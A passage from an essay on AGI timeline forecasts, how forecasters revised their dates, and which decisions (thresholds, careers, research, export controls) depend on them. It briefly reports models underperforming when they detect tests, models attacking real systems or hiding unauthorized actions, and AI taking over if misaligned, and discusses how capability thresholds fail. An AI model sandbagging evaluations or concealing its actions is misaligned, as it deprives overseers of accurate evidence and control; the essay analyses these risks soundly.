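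The dates have also moved in a suspicious way. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the combined forecast for machines that can do every task at 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, so six years of progress had barely changed it. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecast then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers already had access to earlier language models, so the jump looks more like a reaction to a famous product than a forecast.

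### How recent forecasts have done

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many shorter-term predictions can already be checked. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

Todd's record was better, but he also expected progress to be slower than it was. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

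This ranking is only weak evidence, because all the predictions cover the same 18 months, when progress happened to be fast. The errors are therefore closer to one observation than to a dozen. If AI had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate than the company heads. Most of the forecasters were also right about something important, that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd agrees that the effect has been small.

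### The dates behind AI 2027

The best-documented forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes its probabilities and its revisions to them. The group's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027.

The year 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year, and their medians were later, but many readers took it as a prediction of arrival that year. The gap between mode and median is large when a forecast has a long tail. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance to dates some way beyond 2050.

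The table shows how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have changed their median forecasts for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

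| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecast date moved 29 years earlier in under four years. If a forecaster can predict that next year's date will be earlier, this year's date is too late. But after April 2025 both men moved their dates later, as did much of the field. Wiblin (2026) describes how belief in short timelines spread rapidly through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how opinion fully reversed in the second half of the year.

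In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The scenario has takeoff starting 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, takeoff would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

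The April revision was based partly on data and partly on judgement. Kokotajlo's model includes an estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to do, with 80 percent reliability, before it can replace a company's programmers. He cut that estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which may have been sensible but was not based on a measurement.

### November 2026

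The biggest revision came on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace all the human researchers at an AI company to arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would reach the research milestone before 2029.

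Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone was making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

That number is uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1 times, the same calculation has AI speeding up progress by only 8 percent. The 80 percent is also a guess, as METR says.

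Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several other calculations, most of which give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement would be more reassuring if the methods were independent, but several of them extend recent trends from one company. The team also reports that in August even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and the team hasn't yet worked out why it might have been wrong.

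Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. That seems right, since the team moved its median forecast two years later and then sharply earlier within 20 months. Its forecasts are a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but not to plan for that year alone.

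### The longest forecasts

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, cites Ege Erdil of Epoch AI as a good example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median for the automation of all remote work is 2045. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to a hundred years. Ord wrote before the November revisions, and either man may have changed his estimates since.

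These timelines would have been considered short a decade ago. Ord cites Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who points out that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, while many now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Landgrebe and Smith say AGI will never arrive, but they base this on the impossibility arguments rather than an estimate of a date.

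Hastings-Woodhouse argues in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that developers probably can't afford to keep increasing their computing power at the present rate much beyond 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year may start to fall. This is one reason a forecast can have a long tail, with 2028 as the most likely year and 2060 still quite possible.

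### How much is about definitions

The forecasts are for different things.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company | likely 2027 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 |
| 2023 survey | Machines that can do every task | 2047 |
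| 2023 survey | Machines that can do every occupation | 2116 |

Mowshowitz adds that people may mean the time until AI has a given effect on the physical world, until human decisions no longer matter, or until everyone is dead.

Forecasts can differ widely even when they use the same definition. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, although their distributions overlapped a good deal.

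How much the definition of AGI affects a forecast depends on what the forecaster believes about takeoff. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecasts were 2030 for a superhuman programmer and 2031 for an AI that beats top experts at almost everything. He expected the first to lead quickly to the second, so his date for AGI hardly depended on which one he meant. Someone who expects each job to be automated separately and slowly could put the same two milestones forty years apart. Some of the disagreement about dates is therefore disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development.

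### Acting on capabilities instead

If dates are this unreliable, perhaps people should stop using them and watch what the machines can do. Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to do this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). A developer promises in advance to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure ordinary users can't get that help from it.

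The commitment is attractive because people who disagree about the date can all sign it. It takes effect only when such a model arrives, so someone who thinks that is thirty years away can sign without expecting any burden until then, and someone who expects it next spring is still protected if they are right.

Several AI companies had already adopted versions of this idea. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. Their thresholds mostly concern help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

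Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level in self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has adequate safeguards.

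The system has worked, in part, at least once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on its stricter protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Its staff hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold, but they could no longer rule it out.

### Where thresholds fail

OpenAI describes the speed-up in its self-improvement threshold as a lagging indicator. If research runs at five times the 2024 pace for three months before anyone decides that the speed-up meets the threshold, 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace will already have happened.

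A developer can also put the threshold in the wrong place. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated AI research was under control. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and didn't think the report adequately supported it. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. If that partial speed-up is dangerous, a threshold set at full automation comes too late.

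AI research ability is also hard to measure. According to the forum user wunan, Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that all its tests of this ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the top. Such a test can show that a model has passed a low bar, but not by how much. Anthropic also asked staff who used the model heavily how much it sped up their work, and the median answer was a factor of two. METR thought the survey in the later risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

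Independent testers have the same trouble. In spring 2026, Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR has since added harder tasks, but it will presumably have to keep adding them.

A low score can also mean that the testers didn't draw out everything a model can do, or that the model performed below its ability because it detected the test. A developer can treat unclear results as positive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This is safer, but as tests stop giving clear results, it would set off every trigger at once and create intense pressure to relax the rules.

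The "then" half of an if-then commitment can fail too. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its protections fell short. Companies write these commitments, judge whether they have met them and can change them, so there is little reason to expect a promise to stop to be firmest when stopping would do the company the most harm.

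### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that waiting for a clear sign would fail for a different reason. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Among groups of three, only 38 percent had someone report it. If the three had acted independently, the figure would have been about 98 percent. Each student looked around, saw the others sitting calmly and decided it couldn't be an emergency.

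Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm. Besides informing people of a fire, an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for getting up. However impressive the machines became, he argued, some respectable people would still say that real AGI was decades off, and nobody would lose face by agreeing with them.

Yudkowsky also thought that experts couldn't provide the signal. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky reasoned that if even the inventor can't tell, the field will look much the same to most people whether AGI is fifty years away or five.

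### Testing the argument against 2023 to 2026

The social part of this argument has held up poorly. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. After that, nobody had to be embarrassed about raising the subject. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Americans are significantly more worried about AI than they were in 2021, including about harm to themselves and to future people. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Senators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

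People did react to the warning signs. But Yudkowsky could answer that these signs were not a fire alarm, because a fire alarm is supposed to get everyone out of the building. None of the American bills has become law, and the companies are still building more powerful models. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts, almost all of whom agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

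METR's report on Anthropic is the closest thing yet to an alarm, and it fits Yudkowsky's account well. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, but many observers changed their forecasts only after METR, a respected outsider, said something similar. The students in the smoky room needed a similar outside signal. Mowshowitz asks why these observers needed "three people from METR" to believe it, and notes that many sceptics remain even so.

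Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that warning signs would not affect people. His prediction that no single sign would settle the matter has held so far, and a trigger that relies on general agreement would probably not have been activated yet.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. According to its second edition, published in February 2026, AI's abilities are growing quickly, while evidence about the risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

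If-then commitments are meant to avoid this dilemma. A government can agree on the response while the evidence is weak, when agreeing is easy, and impose the expensive measures only if stronger evidence appears. The dilemma remains, though, because someone still has to choose how much evidence is enough. A low threshold will produce false alarms, and a high one may trigger the response too late.

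A false alarm and a missed warning are rarely equally bad. An unnecessary test takes a developer a few weeks and some money, and the developer can drop it the next year. Nobody can undo the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic. This difference is a good reason to trigger inexpensive, reversible measures on weak evidence. It is a much weaker reason to trigger a worldwide ban on such evidence, because the ban would itself be expensive and hard to undo.

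### When a trigger can replace a date

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Warning time is the interval between clear signs that dangerous AI is near and its arrival. Suppose that the danger begins *n* doublings of some capability after the trigger, and that each doubling takes *d* months. The trigger works if

*n* × *d* > delay in noticing + time needed to respond

Suppose the danger lies three doublings beyond the trigger, testers take two months to run the tests and convince people of the result, and the response takes a year. People then need 14 months between the trigger and the danger.

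| Pace after the trigger | Warning time | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 7 months | 21 months | yes |
| Each doubling takes 3.6 months | 10.8 months | no |
| The first takes 3.6 months and each later one half as long as the last | 6.3 months | no |

The first two paces are METR's older and newer figures for how fast its time horizon doubles, so a trigger sensibly designed in early 2025 could already be too late. If the pace is steady, this is easy to fix by setting the trigger earlier. With 3.6-month doublings, a trigger set four doublings ahead gives 14.4 months of warning, which is just enough.

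This remedy fails in a fast takeoff. In the last row, the doublings after the trigger take 3.6 months, then 1.8, then 0.9 and so on, for a total of less than 7.2 months. Even if the danger were a hundred doublings away, people would have too little time. Real progress wouldn't accelerate like this forever, but it wouldn't have to for the remedy to fail. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The trigger would have to go off before the acceleration started, when the evidence would be weaker and more people would call it a false alarm.

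The condition also fails when models outgrow the tests, because nobody can then tell how many doublings remain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings. In the example, a model with a range that wide could have only just reached the trigger or could already be dangerous.

Triggers therefore still require forecasting. They remove the need to predict the year in which the first doubling will begin, but someone has to predict how fast the doublings will come after that. That question is narrower and probably easier, but it isn't easy, since progress in November ran at a pace that was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's August models.

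The other side of the inequality is easier to control. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024, but most of its duties did not yet apply. Every row of the table leaves less time than that. But a company that has already built and tested a safeguard can switch it on in a day, so a trigger might protect people even if the takeoff lasted only a few weeks.

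## Which decisions change with the expected date

A robust action is one worth taking across the whole credible range of dates, such as building a safeguard that would be worth having whether AI arrives in 2027 or in 2060. People don't need a forecast to take such actions. If nearly all useful actions are robust, Harris is right for practical purposes, and most arguments about dates are a waste of time. Some people who take the dangers of AI very seriously think so.

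### Brundage and the Collingridge dilemma

Miles Brundage (2022), who then worked on policy at OpenAI, made the fullest case in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*. His main reason was that people should do mostly the same things across any reasonable range of dates. He wanted developers to assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate on safety, governments to start regulating AI seriously, and both to have more competent, well-meaning staff. He thought all of this was urgent whatever the date. Much of it would help even if AGI never came, because existing AI systems need managing too.

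He also thought forecasting had already provided most of its benefit. By 2022, surveys and books had shown that AGI this century was plausible enough to take seriously, and a slightly better survey was unlikely to persuade anyone who still disagreed. In about ten years of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where more confidence about the date would have helped much, though he admitted he couldn't justify this very well. He also argued that people who spend too much time speculating about dates may damage their reputations, but he considered this his weakest reason.

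Even an accurate forecast can be hard to use. Brundage cites David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they know enough, changing it is hard. Collingridge's answer was to proceed step by step and prefer reversible measures.

A good forecast supplies some of the knowledge needed to prepare early, but it may not help much. Brundage and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare very much, because people still had to study each system once it existed, and nobody could have anticipated some of the risks.

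An organisation can use a system's expected arrival date to judge whether it has time to train new staff, but it can't tell from the date how the system will misbehave.

Brundage granted that AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred years call for different actions. His example of a reasonable forecast was that AGI would probably arrive this century, but probably not in the next few years. Many forecasters now reject the second half of that. (A copy of the essay on LessWrong carries the note "I no longer stand by this post", but this seems to come from the person who reposted it. The original has no such note.)

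### Wentworth's thresholds

Also in 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth put numbers on when the expected date starts to matter. He began by estimating that, at any given time, researchers would need about 18 months to build their best idea for making AI safe, run some basic tests and put it to use. He suspected that the real figure was under six months, but allowed extra because people underestimate how long things take.

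If AGI is less than 18 months away, researchers should work on the best idea they already have. If it is further away, whether 3 years or 30, they should look for a better one.

Wentworth's other threshold, about five years, concerns training. An organisation can recruit an experienced researcher who is useful immediately but probably won't improve much, or a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study. He thought that if AI is more than five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruiting and teaching beginners. The difference between 10 years and 100 might matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but it wouldn't change most decisions.

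One objection is that research doesn't divide neatly into carrying out today's best idea and looking for better ones. Some ideas take four years to develop and others fifteen, and a researcher has to choose between them. Wentworth accepted part of this. He said that if the best idea took five years to put into practice, he would care about the chance of AI arriving in about five years. So his 18 months is an estimate of how long one kind of project takes, and a longer project has a later threshold.

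### Elmore's case for plans that work at any date

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argued that for at least two years people had known enough to act. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models. She thinks a plan is too fragile if every small change in the forecasts affects it. The case for a pause doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become, so it would still hold if progress were faster than anyone expected.

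Elmore had seen people give up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. This is a mistake because a project that peaks in 2029 can do some good in 2027 and 2028, and because someone whose median date for AGI is 2029 still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will come later.

She is right about both mistakes, but her plan depends on the date more than she suggests. It starts from the judgement that the risk is "too high and too close", which is a rough forecast, and few people would join a protest today about a machine they expected in 300 years.

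The best time to ask for a pause may also depend on the expected date. A commenter on Elmore's essay cited Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore replied that people need time to get used to the idea, and that campaigning builds influence instead of using it up. If the fastest progress is a year away, both arguments favour campaigning now. If it is fifteen years away, Shulman's worry is more serious, because governments might pause once, see no benefit and refuse to pause again.

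### Replies to Brundage and Wentworth

Shulman also replied to Brundage that some projects could absorb nearly all the money available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers. If a project pays off only if powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance that it arrives by then doubles the amount worth spending on the project. Shulman's examples included political spending in the United States and funding a preferred AI company, which could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Brundage agreed that the decision to fund a company could depend more on dates than the policies he had in mind did, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

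Brundage also said that he might change his mind if he saw people sensibly change their plans because of research on timelines. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a possible case. Open Philanthropy set up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its funding priorities, and "AI soon" was one of the four hypotheses it studied. This shows that a major funder thought the date mattered to its choices, but it doesn't show that the research changed those choices.

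Another objection is that the date indicates which kind of AI will come first. If AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble today's neural networks. In thirty years, researchers might have replaced them with a different design, and methods for understanding today's networks might not work on the new one. Wentworth answered that people should ask directly which design will come first. But evidence about dates can help answer that question. If the world permanently lost the ability to make advanced chips, for example, AGI would take longer, and researchers would have more time to invent designs that needed less computing power.

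Some plans can work only if AGI arrives late. One is to use genetic methods to help parents have much more intelligent children, who might then work out how to make AI safe. These children would need about twenty years to grow up. An advocate of this work says funders have turned it down because they think AGI is coming too soon.

The plan's value depends heavily on the probability of AGI within twenty years. If that probability is 90 percent, the plan has a 10 percent chance of being in time. If it is 40 percent, the plan has a 60 percent chance, which makes it six times as valuable. Critics also doubt the plan because more intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner, or might still be unable to make it safe.

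### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking one. His own forecast has a median of 2038, with a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within 3 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 100 years.

Ord favors such a wide range of dates because well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that most of the others see less clearly than they do. His second reason is that many of these experts have wide ranges too, even when the public associates them with a single year.

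Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The first is to choose the date that suits current policy, as a government minister might do on hearing that the experts disagree. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until the events have begun.

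Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities should hedge much more. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and begun to bet on an early date.

If AI arrives in 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms further on, and today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt. Ord therefore advises people not to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. He also advises them to avoid statements that will make them look foolish if nothing dramatic happens by 2030.

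When Wiblin interviewed Ord in July, before the November forecasts, Ord's median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. By his own reasoning, he should give some weight to a well-informed group that now thinks automated AI research is likely in 2027, even if he finds its arguments weak.

In the same interview, Ord suggested that a superintelligent system might at first be like a brilliant graduate with little experience of any particular job. It might need between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Someone working on AI safety has to finish their work before the system could take over the world. An employment minister may have longer, because companies might not be able to replace their senior staff right away.

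### Careers and long training

Ord illustrates the choice between fast and slow projects with a book, which needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book would be useless in that case, its expected value is 80 percent of what it would otherwise be.

More generally, suppose a slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives first, and the alternative pays off immediately. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives before the slow project is finished, it is the better choice when it would be more than

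1 / (1 − *p*)

times as valuable as the fast one. At Ord's 20 percent, a book has to be 1.25 times as valuable. At 50 percent it has to be twice as valuable, and at 90 percent ten times.

In reply to Elmore, Benjamin Todd wrote that people can sometimes increase their influence about tenfold by first building skills or an organisation, and that this would be worthwhile even with an 85 percent chance of finishing too late. He agreed that many people should be preparing for careers that peak in the 2030s. But he thought the shift towards earlier expected dates between 2022 and 2024 had made general movement-building less attractive relative to working on AI directly.

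A five-year doctorate is a closer call. If it would make someone three times as useful, it is the better choice unless the chance of AI arriving within five years is more than two thirds. Moving the median forecast from 2033 to 2029 could therefore reverse the decision, while moving it from 2040 to 2050 would hardly affect it. Students can also do useful work before they graduate. Elmore organised students during her own doctorate at Harvard, and she thinks people are wrong to say that a PhD is obviously out of the question.

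Few people work on AI safety now and many more may do so later, which makes immediate work more valuable. The formula leaves this out, and Ord thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

### Founding a field

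New fields grow slowly at first. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded, has grown to more than 10,000 members in 17 years. Its members pledge part of their income to effective charities.

If AI had arrived after two years, either founder would probably have done more good by working alone. The better choice seems to change somewhere between five and ten years, depending on how fast the field grows. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* applies this to AI safety in China, where building a strong community of researchers would probably take a long time. That work looks more valuable if AI arrives later, partly because China's attitude to safety is then more likely to matter. If AI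 arrives soon, writing detailed plans that use existing safety techniques is better.

### Research direction

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside AI systems. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped they would succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". On this view, the field's usefulness depends on which happens first. A ten-year project to explain neural networks completely is a poor choice if such models are two years away, but may be an excellent one if they are twenty years away.

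Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

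This looks like what Wentworth would recommend to someone who expected AI within 18 months. But Lindsey's reasons are about existing models. They do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide unauthorized actions. Staff have to investigate these incidents whatever they think about AGI. This supports Brundage, because a big research decision changed for reasons that have little to do with a forecast.

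The date may matter more to researchers who don't have access to the latest models. A university group choosing between a six-month study of current systems and a theory that would take five years to develop has to guess whether today's designs will still be in use when the theory is finished. Ord notes that nine years before his essay, neither large language models nor the design behind them existed.

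### Export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. If the decisive period for AI comes before China can make equivalent chips, the controls give America and its allies an advantage during that period. If it comes later, the controls may have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry.

Ord thinks this could well have happened by 2035, since China would have had 13 years to catch up. He says the White House considered the danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. So the best policy might flip between 2028 and 2035, with the date depending on how quickly Chinese manufacturers improve.

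If China does catch up, the export controls may not be entirely to blame, because its government was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips years before 2022. The controls' share of the blame depends on how much they sped up that effort. Collingridge's advice is also hard to apply to them, because America can lift the controls quickly, but China would still have its new factories.

Ord told Wiblin that there is no point in a European government trying to build an advanced AI industry if AI is two years away, but that it could be the most important thing to do if AI is ten years away.

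### Laws and elections

Whoever is in office when AI arrives will make many of the important decisions. One commenter on Elmore's essay concluded that people who plan to specialise in advising one American party should lean towards Republicans if AI is likely to arrive before the presidential term ends in January 2029, and treat the parties more equally otherwise.

The table assumes even odds in every later election. The first two probabilities are approximate readings of forecasts from early 2026, and the third is hypothetical.

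| Forecast | Chance AI arrives before January 2029 | Chance a Republican is president when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 55% |
| Kokotajlo | 28% | 64% |
| Someone with a very early date | 70% | 85% |

The expected date is hardly a reason to prefer either party under Ord's forecast, but it is a very strong reason under the last forecast. Moving the date from 2028 to 2030 could change the decision, but moving it from 2035 to 2045 could not.

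New laws also take time. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to come into force, so a government that expects AI within two years should mostly use powers it already has. With five years or more, it has time to pass new laws as well. The content of those laws may not depend much on the date, though. David Manheim, another commenter on Elmore's essay, argued that people facing mass unemployment or extinction need the same policies whether it happens in five years or seven.

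Helping candidates for junior offices takes longer to have an effect. A state legislator might take a decade to reach a position with real influence over AI, so Forethought considers such help more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045.

International agreements may need years of thought as well. Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were scrapping nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. He thinks rival countries might one day destroy matching numbers of AI chips. Anyone who expects AI in 2038 should be paying people to think of ideas like this, though there is no time to wait for them if AI is coming next year.

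### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, advise governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They want better early warning of problems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders such as software companies to use AI against attackers. These are good examples of robust actions, since a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal in 2027 or a superintelligence in 2050.

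But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their other proposals help only if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They favour competition between developers, including the open release of models, because relying on a few tightly guarded companies creates single points of failure. If a model that could help someone start a pandemic is two years away, releasing it openly could be an irreversible disaster. If such models are twenty years away, today's open models may give defenders a lot of useful practice first. The advice on open models therefore depends on the expected date, though the general advice to build resilience mostly doesn't.

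### How officials have used dates

Governments have used expected dates to justify policy. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by a committee of its National Science and Technology Council. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

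The committee also argued, much as Brundage did, that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not those worries were justified, and it supported research on longer-term risks. Its forecast may still prove right, since AGI in 2038 would have been 22 years away. But a government that took seriously a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2027 might have spent more of the following decade preparing for it.

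In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 didn't prove this. Many users found it disappointing, but it improved on earlier models roughly in line with the existing trend. Krishnan's remark is close to the mistake Ord warns ministers about, because it treats one credible outcome as certain.

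### The thresholds in December 2026

When Wentworth proposed his thresholds, he noted that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff wouldn't happen within 18 months. They disagreed about whether it was 10 or 100 years away, but by his reasoning that disagreement made no difference to their choice of research.

Counting from December 2026, his 18 months end in June 2028 and his five years in late 2031. Lifland and colleagues think AI that can replace all the researchers at an AI company will likely arrive in 2027, while in early 2026 Ord put the chance of transformative AI arriving by early 2029 at only about 10 percent. These forecasts are for different things, and replacing the researchers might not lead to takeoff immediately. But someone who expects takeoff to follow within months should now be building and testing the best existing safety methods, while someone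 who shares Ord's view should still put most of their effort into finding better ones.

The same is true of training. On Ord's figures, a brilliant beginner who needs five years of study has an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, so an organisation should often choose them over a slightly less promising person who is ready now. If the chance is only 30 percent, the beginner has to be more than three times as valuable as the person who is ready now.

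Wentworth's reasoning hasn't changed, but forecasters now give dates on both sides of his thresholds. Whether AI arrives in 2045 or 2116 still makes almost no difference to these two choices.

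## Calculating how to divide effort and what a better forecast is worth

A student usually has to choose one career, but a large funder or a whole research field can prepare for several arrival dates at once and has to decide how much effort each should get. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that a 20 percent chance of early arrival may deserve more than 20 percent of the effort. Only the people working on AI safety now will have had the chance to help if AI arrives early, while many others will have had decades to work on it if AI arrives late.

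### Why scarce work counts for more

Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, with 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000 equally likely. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, though the last increase takes a hundred times as much work as the first. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.3 percentage points if the field will do 50 researcher-years in total, but only 0.03 points if it will do 500.

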